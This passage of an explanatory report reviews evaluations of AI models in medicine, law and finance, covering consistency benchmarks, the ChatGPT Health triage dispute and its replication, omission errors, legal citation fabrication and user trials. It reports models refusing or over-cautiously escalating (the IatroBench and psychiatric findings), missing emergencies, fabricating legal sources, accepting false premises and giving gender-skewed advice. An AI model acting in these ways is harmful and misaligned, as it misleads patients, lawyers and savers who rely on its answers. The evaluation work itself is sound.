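| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% on the strict measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than seven points behind the leader on a single try but more than 29 points behind on consistency.

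The single-try score better estimates how likely one patient is to get a right answer to one question. Consistency matters more to a hospital or law firm, which will use the model thousands of times and has to decide in advance which answers to check. Staff can handle certain cases themselves if the model fails on a recognisable kind, but if its failures are unpredictable, they have to check every answer and lose much of the saving.

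Kelly and colleagues found more unpredictable failures than a hospital would want. Failing one question only weakly predicted failure on the others in its family of four similar questions. In most families where a leading model made errors, it answered three questions correctly on all six attempts and made errors only on the other. So a pharmacist who sees a model handle three similar prescriptions well has learned less about how it will handle the next one than she might think. She could reasonably trust a junior colleague after the same trial, because people who can do three such calculations can usually do a fourth.

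An inconsistent model is also more likely to fail when a task has many steps. A model preparing a tax return may have to read 16 figures correctly, and one misread figure can make the whole return wrong. The benchmark leaves out checks that are often part of real work and would catch some of these errors.

There are good reasons not to apply these percentages directly to medicine or law. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers were errors in reading images. On families of text questions alone, the top nine models scored between 83% and 97% on the strict measure. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but nobody tested whether they could answer the same question correctly 16 times in a row. If their mistakes were random, they would do so only about one time in five. Still, the leading models can solve difficult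 problems in mathematics and science but remain somewhat unreliable at much easier tasks, so a high score on a hard medical exam is weak evidence that a model will always read the units on a lab report correctly.

### What a score can support

When the same people test several models in the same way, the scores are good evidence of which model is better at the tested tasks, but the ranking may not hold even for closely related work. In *InclusionMed*'s rerun of HealthBench Professional, GPT-6 Astra beat the other leading models in all six named specialties. On PhysicianBench, where a model has to find information and enter orders in a simulated patient record system, GPT-6 Astra completed 46 of 100 cases, while Claude Fable 5.1 completed 62. The better choice for a clinic may therefore depend on whether it wants a model to give second opinions or enter orders.

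Scores can also show where models are weak. The ten leading models in *InclusionMed*'s index had a median score on HealthBench Professional of 69.1 for communicating with patients but 48.8 for safety and ethics, where scores ranged from 21.0 to 62.5. All ten did worse at planning and carrying out treatment than at assessment and diagnosis. Developers can use such results to decide what to fix, and hospitals to decide what to test themselves.

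The collaboration's results for administrative work come from CHI-Bench, which has 75 cases from American healthcare administration, including prior authorisation, a task Anthropic already sells Claude to help with. The best models completed only about a quarter of the cases. One failed check fails the whole case, so a draft that failed could still save a clerk some time. But these results give an insurer little reason to let a model handle such cases alone.

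None of these scores estimates how often a model seriously harms someone. Points measure quality, and a reply can earn most of them while including a dangerous suggestion. The developers also chose difficult conversations, so the mix differs from what people usually ask. HealthBench has only 482 conversations about emergencies, which is too few to show that an error is very rare.

The scores don't show how real users would fare either. GDPval's prompts supply the full context, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when the prompts supplied less. Users often leave out the fact that matters, such as the cold remedy the man with toothache had been taking. Good models ask for missing information, but on HealthBench Professional, gathering and clarifying information was the weakest area for seven of the ten leading models in *InclusionMed*. No benchmark in the index is mainly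 about helping patients and the public, although hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT about health every week.

A model's safety in a given workplace depends on things the benchmark's makers couldn't include, such as how up to date the records are and whether anyone has time to check the output. It also depends on the country. *InclusionMed* could identify a country for 338 of its 1,034 tasks, and 318 of those were American. A model that knows American drug names and referral rules may give worse advice in Nairobi, where a user's alternatives may also be worse. The collaboration says that hospitals still have to validate a model where they intend to use it.

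### Developers that write their own tests

OpenAI wrote HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and GDPval, and then used all three to promote its models. In the two health benchmarks, an OpenAI model also grades the responses. *MDIA* warns of a conflict of interest when the company that issues a benchmark also sells a model.

A company's benchmark can favor its own models even if nobody cheats, because the company naturally tests for the qualities it has worked on. OpenAI says that its network of physicians informs how ChatGPT responds, and that the same physicians' feedback becomes the criteria for judging it. ChatGPT's responses may therefore fit the preferences of the people who wrote the test, while a rival's equally safe model may lose points for a different style.

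There is evidence that AI companies' benchmarks don't simply favor their own models. A Claude model ranked first when OpenAI published GDPval, and two OpenAI models ranked above every Gemini model on Google's own consistency test. GPT-6 Astra also kept its lead on HealthBench Professional when the InclusionMed Collaboration ran the test, but the rerun used OpenAI's rubrics and an OpenAI grader, so it couldn't detect bias in either.

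Developers can reply that anyone may inspect the rubrics and code. Justin Norden, who runs the health AI company Qualified Health, welcomed HealthBench partly because others could verify it, and Nigam Shah of Stanford Health Care praised its use of physicians' criteria. Because OpenAI published its materials, outsiders were able to find that scores shift with the setup, that the check on the grader covered only the shared criteria, and that HealthBench no longer distinguishes between current models. A company that reports only a private test avoids this scrutiny.

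Outsiders can inspect the scoring and disagree with a weight of −9 for suggesting massage, but the code contains no right answer to check the weight against. Publishing the questions also lets other companies train on them, deliberately or by accident, which can raise scores without making the models any better at medicine. Google published only about a fifth of its questions for that reason, and Vals AI keeps most of its finance questions private. Hospitals and banks can't check questions they never see, so they have to trust whoever holds them, which is easier when the holder doesn't also sell one of the models.

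## Independent tests with constructed cases

A hospital that doesn't want to rely on a developer's own benchmark can look for independent tests. These often use vignettes, or short invented cases, so the test designers have to decide what the model sees, how it may answer and which answer is right. In a dispute over ChatGPT Health, changing the wording and the answer format moved the measured rate of missed emergencies from 17% to 50% on the same four cases.

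### The ChatGPT Health triage study

A team at Mount Sinai in New York began testing ChatGPT Health on 9 January 2026, two days after its launch. They asked it how urgently invented patients needed care (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*). They wrote 30 cases in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as lab results. They collected 960 responses by running each of the 60 versions under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and gender, whether someone close to the patient had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care.

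ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department now. Three physicians independently used clinical guidelines to set the correct answers, and they agreed closely. For half the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring letters.

The study's best-known result is that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, meaning that it advised less urgent care than the patients needed. Only four vignettes had D as their single correct answer, and these were two patients in two versions each:

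| Emergency vignette | Answered C instead of D |
|---|---|
| Asthma attack, with test results | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| **Total** | **33 of 64 (52%)** |

Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. The miss rate would have been 16% without the asthma case and 88% without the ketoacidosis case. The 52% rate therefore mostly reflects one asthma patient and is weak evidence about emergencies in general. The 16 conditions added little because, as a peer reviewer pointed out, they hardly changed the answers, so the 960 responses were not really 960 independent tests.

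The asthma patient was 36 and had been wheezing for 12 hours, with only partial relief from four uses of an inhaler. In the version with test results, the carbon dioxide in the patient's blood was slightly raised. People having an asthma attack usually breathe fast and blow off carbon dioxide, so a raised level is a bad sign, which suggests that they are tiring. ChatGPT Health described the flare as needing prompt attention, but it gave more weight to the fact that the patient could still speak in full sentences.

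Ketoacidosis is a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. In several responses, ChatGPT Health correctly named the condition in a 23-year-old with diabetes but still advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Oddly, it made this mistake only when it had the lab results. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that normal values elsewhere in the results may have had a reassuring effect. However, five responses about one invented patient are weak evidence.

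The reviewer had also questioned the small number of emergencies, so on 27 January the team tested four textbook ones: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Adding these to the original 64 would lower the under-triage rate to 17%. In OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, said the trouble was in more complicated cases with an "element of time". That seems a fair reading, although the study had only two such cases.

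ChatGPT Health also recommended more care than was needed. When the right answer was to stay at home, it recommended a doctor 65% of the time, and 95% of the time when it was given only symptoms and history. These figures are also imprecise because they come from eight vignettes.

Digital Health Insights' *ChatGPT downplayed more than half of cases that required emergency care* (2026) overstated the findings when it described the product as "easily persuaded by friends and family". In borderline cases, a reassuring remark from someone close to the patient raised the share of changed answers from 3% to 13%. Only 21 of the 40 changes made the advice less urgent, and the team found no significant effect on under-triage in the clear-cut cases.

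In a less publicised finding, the banner that directs people to a crisis line appeared for only four of the 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette gave symptoms alone, and in none of the 16 when it added normal lab results. Normal lab results do not make a suicidal person safer, so this inconsistency is hard to defend.

### OpenAI's objection

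OpenAI welcomed the research but rejected its design. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Digital Health Insights, OpenAI argues that people are meant to use the product in conversations, adding context by answering follow-up questions. Medical Economics reports that only a limited number of users had access at the time and that OpenAI was still working on safety before a wider release.

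The prompt was unlike a normal chat. It instructed ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, explain itself in at most 150 words, and choose a lettered answer even if it would normally ask a question first. The same peer reviewer had raised this problem before publication and suggested letting the model answer freely. The team kept the lettered answers, acknowledged the limitation, and confirmed that they had tried no other wording.

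Ramaswamy and colleagues answer that their vignettes gave ChatGPT Health the best possible conditions, since the information was complete and well organised. They argue that if it misses half the emergencies under those conditions, it is unlikely to do better with a real patient's muddled account. This is only partly convincing, because a conversation can recover some of what a real patient leaves out, and the prompt did not allow follow-up questions. Neither side had evidence about whether incomplete accounts reduce accuracy more than follow-up questions improve it.

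### The replication

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, investigated how much of the result came from the format. ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia, where they work, so they tested the underlying models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through programming interfaces.

Their first study used 17 new scenarios that AI models drafted under a physician's direction. Five models chose the right level of urgency 64% of the time under the exam-style instructions and 70% of the time when they received an ordinary patient's message and could answer freely.

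The researchers then gave each model the same asthma case 25 times in each format. Three models did much worse when they had to pick a letter. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department four times, Gemini 3 Flash six times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never, but all three recommended emergency care every time when they could answer in their own words. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

In the second study, the researchers used the 60 original vignettes and changed one thing at a time. They ran six models with the original prompt, then removed only the instructions about how to answer. They also rewrote each case as a patient might put it, without adding or removing facts, and asked for either a free answer or a single letter. A physician checked the rewrites, and the team replaced eight that had changed a case's content or urgency. Two AI judges converted the free answers into letters.

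| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original instructions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's style | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time, accuracy fell by about three points when the models received a patient-style message and answered in free text, and under-triage of the emergencies tripled. The format closest to ordinary use gave the worst result, which counts against OpenAI's objection.

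The answers look better than their scores. Every free-text miss was a C. For the ketoacidosis patient without test results, the models typically said that this looked like ketoacidosis and told the patient to check glucose and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore its conditions, so they gave many of these answers a C. The scale has no level for "today", so this advice scored the same as telling the patient to see someone the day after tomorrow.

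About 60% of all the free answers made emergency care depend on information the model did not have yet, and 37% asked the patient a question. The test ended without the reply a real patient would have given.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their design. The models wrote a new response in each format, so a difference in scores may come from different advice as well as different scoring. The study had no second turn of conversation, and only one physician checked the rewrites and audited a small sample of answers. An earlier version of the paper blamed the format rather than the models' ability and suggested that natural conversation rescues triage, but the researchers now write that the evidence doesn't support this in general.

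### What remains of the two studies

The 52% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often AI models, or even ChatGPT Health, miss emergencies. But the replication provides some of the best evidence that ChatGPT Health had a real problem in January 2026. Given the asthma case with test results and the original prompt, the six models chose the emergency department in 12 out of 12 runs, while ChatGPT Health had done so in only 3 of 16. Both used the same letter format, so the format can't explain the gap. The gap might be due to a weaker model, since the Mount Sinai team's log lists a version of GPT-5 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, as the model behind ChatGPT Health.

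In the asthma case without test results, however, the six models chose D in only 4 of 12 runs with the original prompt and did worse in every other format. Either the models all make the same mistake or the physicians' label is too strict. The physician who audited the replication did not think this patient had to go to the emergency department.

The finding about the crisis banner also stands, because the replication didn't examine it and it came from comparing two versions of the same patient. The replication's main lesson, that a single format can't give a trustworthy rate, holds too. But the replication isn't evidence that ChatGPT Health is safe, because it never tested the product.

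Another research group gave the 60 vignettes to OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians that looks up medical sources before it answers (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026, *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test*). OpenEvidence under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies and none of the emergencies that included test results, according to *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026). This is further evidence that products can differ greatly on the same cases.

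OpenAI has since replaced the model and redesigned the product, so the study does not cover the version the company released to all American adults in July. The Mount Sinai team plans to keep testing updated versions, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

### Psychiatric emergencies

Weilnhammer and colleagues found the opposite pattern in psychiatry, where models missed few emergencies and raised many false alarms. They tested 15 models on 112 cases, spread evenly over four levels of urgency. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases and a psychiatrist checked them. Another AI model then rewrote each case as a message from the patient or someone close to them that included every relevant fact.

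The models under-triaged 23 of 415 emergency trials, or 5.5%. The uncertainty is wide, from about 2% to 16%, because the trials came from only 28 emergency cases. Two open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 4 Maverick, made 14 of the 23 errors, while seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, made none.

Seven of the 15 models under-triaged a person with severe panic who had barely eaten for five days and could not stay safe alone, and five under-triaged a person with dementia and acute delirium who was refusing food, fluids and medication. In most of the misses, the response described how badly the person was deteriorating but then cited the absence of a suicidal plan or violence. The models seem to have relied on the best-known signs of a psychiatric emergency. ChatGPT Health showed a similar pattern, doing well on textbook emergencies but badly on the asthma attack.

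The other 763 errors were all too cautious. When a patient needed an appointment within a week, the models got the urgency right only 20% of the time and usually recommended faster care. GPT-5.4 caught every emergency but chose the right level in only 43% of cases overall. Grok-4 missed one emergency in 26 and was right 72% of the time. Which is better depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Sending a person with mild depression to an emergency department wastes a night and may put them off asking again, but missing a delirium can be fatal.

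The researchers also asked the models for a one-sentence recommendation without mentioning triage or the four levels. Accuracy rose from 53% to 59%, and the share of emergencies the models recognised rose from 94% to 96%. So answer format does not always matter as much as it did for the asthma patient. The messages were long, typically over 500 words, and contained everything the model needed, which may have made the advice depend less on how the researchers asked for it.

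Several of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells a health assistant, and Microsoft paid for the clinicians' ratings. The study did not test that assistant.

### What models leave out

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) examined whole treatment plans rather than a single triage decision. The researchers built 100 cases in ten specialties, including dermatology and nephrology, from real messages in which primary care doctors at Stanford had asked a specialist for advice. They altered the details to protect the patients. The paper first appeared in December 2025, and its current version covers models tested in May and June 2026.

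A panel of 29 physicians, 23 of them specialists, rated 4,249 actions a doctor might take in these cases, such as ordering a particular test or starting a drug. Three physicians rated each action on a scale from 1, meaning that taking it could cause severe harm, to 9, meaning that omitting it could. The researchers counted an error as severe only if all three had given the extreme rating. They considered medical harm to the patient but not cost.

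One case concerned a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had reacted severely to an infusion of her cancer drug and wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the next dose, involving her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested going ahead with the infusion, more slowly and with drugs to reduce the reaction, although the guidance after a reaction that severe is to stop.

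The study compared 20 language models with four tools built for clinicians, which search medical sources before they answer. The share of cases with at least one potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% for the best system to 24.6% for the worst. The four clinical tools had the lowest rates, with no significant differences among them. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst model's advice was better than none. This is a weak comparison, however, because few doctors would do nothing. In another experiment, the researchers compared the models with physicians.

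More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, where the models failed to recommend something the patient needed. Omissions are harder to catch than dangerous recommendations, because a doctor can question a strange dose she sees in a plan but has to think of a missing test herself.

The 80% figure probably exaggerates the danger to a competent doctor's patients. The AI grader often counted an action as missing if the model had implied it without stating it, and many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. A doctor who reads "start antibiotics" will usually tell the patient when to come back, without needing a reminder to do so. A patient who asks a chatbot directly has nobody to supply the missing advice, so the same omission matters more. Wu and colleagues warn that their rates describe this set of cases and are not estimates of how often patients come to harm.

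A smaller test, *IatroBench* (2026), supports the same conclusion. It gave six models separate scores for harm from omissions and harm from recommendations. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 for omissions and 0.09 for recommendations. Excessive caution learned in safety training can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 4 Maverick had by far the highest omission score, 2.28, and was not one of the two models ranked as most safety-trained. A Claude Opus model did the grading and a Claude Opus model had the lowest omission score, so the ranking deserves some suspicion.

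### Legal research tools

In law, the best-known independent test is now mainly of historical interest. Magesh, Surani and colleagues published *Hallucination-Free?* in 2024, when companies were promoting AI research tools as a solution to invented cases. The tools search a legal database before they answer, and LexisNexis advertised its linked citations as "hallucination-free".

The researchers wrote roughly 200 questions and checked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that did not support its claims. Lexis+ AI hallucinated 17% of the time and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 33%. GPT-4, which had no legal database to search, did so 43% of the time. Searching a database helped, but lawyers using these tools would still need to check every answer.

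The result depends a good deal on the definition. A citation can link to a real case that does not support the sentence it follows, so LexisNexis could have kept a promise about its links and still done badly on this test. The broader definition is more useful to a lawyer because a real case cited for a point it does not support can mislead everyone for longer than an invented case, which a judge will notice quickly.

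Some questions contained deliberate mistakes. One was why Justice Ginsburg had dissented in the Supreme Court decision that legalised same-sex marriage nationwide. She had joined the majority, but Ask Practical Law AI, another tool in the study, accepted the premise and added false information about the case. Clients are often mistaken about their legal position, so a research tool has to be able to correct a false premise.

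These figures are for products from the spring of 2024, so they are a poor guide to the tools that lawyers can buy now. In October 2025, Vals AI published a comparison of three legal research products and ChatGPT with lawyers who answered the same questions, a human comparison that the older study lacked. The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. The newer study included none of the products that Magesh and colleagues had tested, so the two studies can't show how much any one tool improved.

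### Tax and savings questions

The British consumer group Which? used a similar trap in November 2025, when it put 40 questions about money, law, health, travel and consumer rights to six AI tools. Its experts scored the answers for accuracy, usefulness and other qualities. Perplexity came first with 71%, ChatGPT scored 64%, and Meta AI came last with 55%.

In one question, the user asked how to invest a £25,000 annual ISA allowance. An ISA is a British savings or investment account with tax-free returns, and the allowance was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot gave advice without pointing out the mistake, so a saver who followed it could have broken the tax rules. A human adviser would very probably have caught the mistake, because the limit is one of the first things to check.

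The ISA question is more informative than the scores. A total of 64% combines accuracy with clarity and other qualities, and covers five subjects with only 40 questions, so it can't show how often ChatGPT gives bad financial advice. The ISA answer is a specific failure that a developer can fix and anyone can retest, but it doesn't show how often savers make that mistake, or how many would discover it when they tried to pay the money in.

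Tax returns are easier to mark because the correct figures follow from the rules. In 2025 the tax software company Column Tax published TaxCalcBench, a test of whether models could work out 51 simplified American federal returns from complete information. The best models got fewer than a third right, often because they used the tax tables incorrectly or made errors about who qualified for a credit. Current models very probably do much better. Column Tax sells software that does this work, so it had an interest in the result, though marking a calculation leaves little room for bias.

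Neither test covers the harder part of financial advice, such as deciding whether a widow should pay off her mortgage or keep the cash. Good advisers might disagree about that, so a test of it would need a panel to decide which answers are acceptable, as the medical studies did.

### Cases, wording and the right answer

Constructed cases are useful for showing that a failure can happen. Once a tool has told a saver how to invest more than the legal limit, a larger sample isn't needed to establish that. Constructed cases also help isolate a cause, as when normal lab results made the crisis banner disappear. When several models get the same cases in the same format, comparing their results is informative even if the absolute rates aren't.

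The rates are much weaker evidence because they depend on which cases the researchers chose. ChatGPT Health was right in 128 of 128 responses to the textbook emergencies but in only 4 of 32 responses to the asthma attack. A company could honestly report the first figure and a critic the second. OpenAI's claim that its latest models recommend emergency care more than 99% of the time when they should also depends on which emergencies it included, so it is hard to interpret. The 128 correct responses also came from only four patients, each in two versions. Even if they had come from 128 different patients, the true miss rate could still be about 2%.

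A model can do worse when a case is reworded, even if the medical facts stay the same. Wu and colleagues made ten variants of each of their cases, changing details that specialists had agreed should not affect the advice. Every model did worse on the variants, and the general-purpose models declined more than the clinical tools. A test that uses only one wording per case will therefore tend to miss some failures.

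The reference answers are also less certain than they appear from the percentages. When the physician in the triage replication reviewed 15 disputed answers, their own urgency rating fell within the original study's accepted range for only six. In the psychiatric study, pairs of clinicians chose the same level 63% of the time. When under-triage was measured only on cases that at least three-quarters of the clinicians called emergencies, it rose from 5.5% to 8.1%. Wu and colleagues counted an error as severe only if three physicians agreed, which excludes doubtful cases but also any error that only two of the three considered severe.

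Researchers can partly address this by running each case in several wordings and formats and publishing how often their experts disagreed. The lack of follow-up questions is harder to fix. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's replies in advance, so that a question such as whether the inhaler has worked gets the same answer for every model before it gives advice. They call this the most important missing experiment in the field, and it would directly test OpenAI's objection.

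## Experiments with people using the models

Constructed cases don't test how people describe a problem to a model or what they decide to do with its answer. To test this, researchers give some volunteers a model and compare their decisions with those of people who worked without it. In the best-known medical experiment of this kind, models that did well on their own did not measurably help the people using them.

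### The Oxford study

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having a medical problem at home. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had in mind.

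The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group supplied 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models:

| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Chose the right course of action, working alone | Mentioned a relevant condition when talking to participants |
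|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course in fewer than 44.2%. The control group, which used a search engine, chose the right course about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher, which implies a rate between 40% and 50%. Participants did worse at naming conditions with a model even though the model could usually identify them when given the whole scenario.

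Choosing the right course of action matters more than naming the condition, because a man with bleeding around his brain needs to reach a hospital whether or not he knows what is wrong. The models alone chose correctly 56% of the time on average, and the participants about 43%, a much smaller drop than for naming the condition. Because the models were often wrong themselves, even perfect communication would have left more than four in ten people with the wrong plan.

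### Information lost in both directions

Some participants never gave the model all the relevant information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of it. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked.

Information was also lost between the models' replies and the participants' answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations, but participants included only about half of those mentions in their answers. A model typically suggested two or more conditions, of which 34% were right. Of the conditions participants listed, 39% were right, so participants were barely better than chance at picking out the right suggestions.

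The model's answers caused some of these problems. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One got advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. In two other conversations, the model's first answer was correct, but it added wrong ones as the user gave more detail.

When a patient's account is incomplete, doctors ask questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. Medical benchmarks usually start after the history has been taken.

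Tests without human participants did not predict the problem either. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about conditions where their users scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with AI models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and they struggled with different scenarios than people did. A company that tests its health product on simulated patients could therefore fix the wrong problems.

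### Whether the result still holds

The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024 and published the study in February 2026. GPT-4o, the newest model named in the study, had come out about 21 months before publication, in May 2024, and OpenAI had since launched ChatGPT Health. The study is therefore weak evidence about the accuracy of current models. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether users would benefit.

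There is reason to expect some improvement. OpenAI's panel of physicians found that GPT-5.5 Instant failed to ask for needed context less often than physicians did, so people using it should leave out less of the information it needs. It's less clear that a more knowledgeable model helps people choose between its suggestions, unless it also recommends one clear plan.

Little newer work has tested this with members of the public. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* used simulated patients, which the Oxford study suggests are a poor guide to real ones. The accuracy of six models changed by no more than six percentage points between a single question and an ordinary conversation, which seems to conflict with the Oxford result. But accuracy fell markedly when the simulated patients had cognitive biases, as many real patients do.

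Repeating the Oxford study with current models would provide much better evidence and needn't cost much. Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 each, about £2,900 in all. Doctors' and researchers' time would cost more than that, but a company with 300 million weekly health users could easily afford it.

### Legal work

The results in law are more encouraging, though the volunteers were law students rather than members of the public. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an early trial by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently. The improvements in analysis were largest among the weakest students.

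Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, tested two newer tools. They first released the results in March 2025. The 127 students, from the universities of Minnesota and Michigan, completed six assignments, which included analysing a complaint, writing a persuasive letter and drafting a non-disclosure agreement. They worked without AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that reasons through a problem before answering, or with Vincent AI, a tool from the company vLex that looks up legal sources first. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) and vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025) give these figures from the working paper:

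| | o1-preview | Vincent AI | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality, on four of the six assignments | 10–28% | 8–15% | – |
| Time saved, on five of the six | 12–28% | 14–37% | – |
| Fabrications found, in total | 11 | 3 | 4 |

The published article reports larger gains in productivity, of 50% to 130%, which presumably combine speed with quality.

Quality improved mostly because the writing was clearer, better organised and more professional, though clear writing can make a legal mistake harder to notice. O1-preview also deepened the analysis in three assignments, but the evidence that either tool made the work more accurate was mixed.

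If the assignments were split equally among the three conditions, students using o1-preview produced about one fabrication for every 23 assignments. That rate is far too high for court filings unless someone checks every source. vLex advertised that its tool hallucinated "even less than humans", but the difference between three fabrications and four could easily be chance. vLex and OpenAI lent their tools to the study free of charge, but neither funded it.

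A newer trial from Minnesota tested whether using AI weakens students' own reasoning. About 100 students took part, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. Those who used AI to summarise a set of legal materials did 50% to 70% better at that task. They also did better at the legal analysis that followed, which everyone completed without AI, presumably because they started it with a better understanding of the law.

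Everyone then used AI to revise a memo. Weak drafts often improved, while strong ones sometimes got worse. The researchers suggest that the AI had replaced careful thinking. That is plausible, but some of the pattern may be chance, because students with unusually good first drafts would tend to do a little worse on a second attempt anyway. The study had no comparison group that revised without AI.

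### Checking debt cases in Los Angeles

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most useful legal experiment for a buyer, because it measured accuracy on a real task with checkable answers. A court can enter a default judgment against someone who doesn't respond to a lawsuit. Before doing so in a debt case, court staff in Los Angeles have to verify more than a dozen requirements, such as whether the company sued in time, and they spend about four minutes on each case.

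The researchers built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that recommends whether a case meets each requirement and quotes the passages it relied on. They then trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly gave some of them the assistant. Students with the assistant were on average about 5 percentage points more accurate per requirement (a relative gain of 6.0%) and took 25.9% less time. On whether the debtor's last payment was recent enough, accuracy was 88% with the assistant and 78% without it.

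The assisted students did better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, though the difference was not statistically significant. In the Oxford study, by contrast, the models did better without their users. One likely reason is that the students had little to explain to the assistant, which already had the case file. They could also check a quoted date faster than they could find it in 55 pages.

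Much of the gain in overall accuracy came from assisted students wrongly rejecting fewer valid cases, so the gain for debtors is less certain. Of the 11 cases with defects serious enough to block a judgment, unassisted students caught eight and assisted students caught nine. Assisted students caught one fewer defect involving debtors' addresses than unassisted students did.

### Decisions about money

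Very few experiments seem to have tested whether people make better choices when they save, borrow or invest with a model's help. This is a large gap, since *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys finding that around half of American and British adults use AI for financial guidance.

Choukhmane and colleagues had 1,000 American adults describe their finances and ask for advice on spending and investing. They adapted these requests to simulated people of different ages and incomes, sent them to GPT-5.2, and calculated what would happen if the simulated people followed the advice every year. Nearly all the simulated people would have more than $10,000 in savings by age 30, and most of their risky investments would be in diversified funds rather than single shares or crypto. By contrast, many of the real respondents had saved little. The advice was weaker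 on harder questions. For example, GPT-5.2 advised people to cut their spending sharply after losing a job, even when they had enough savings to avoid doing so.

What users wrote also affected the advice. The model recommended larger shareholdings in response to requests written by men than to those written by women, and about two-thirds of the gap came from differences in what they wrote. The rest came from the model, which recommended more shares when the researchers labelled the same request as a man's. A more structured request with full financial details produced better advice on smoothing spending over time. As in the Oxford study, users who don't know what to mention may get a worse answer.

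The simulated people always follow the model's advice, which real investors often fail to do. Someone who moves her savings into a share fund on a model's advice and sells in the first crash could end up poorer than if she had left the money in the bank. Choukhmane and colleagues say that they studied the advice and not how people respond to it.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), people divided an imaginary $1,000, £1,000 or ₹100,000 among invented funds. The experiment tested whether a model can manipulate investors, so it doesn't show whether a model trying to help them would succeed.

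### When the advice is wrong

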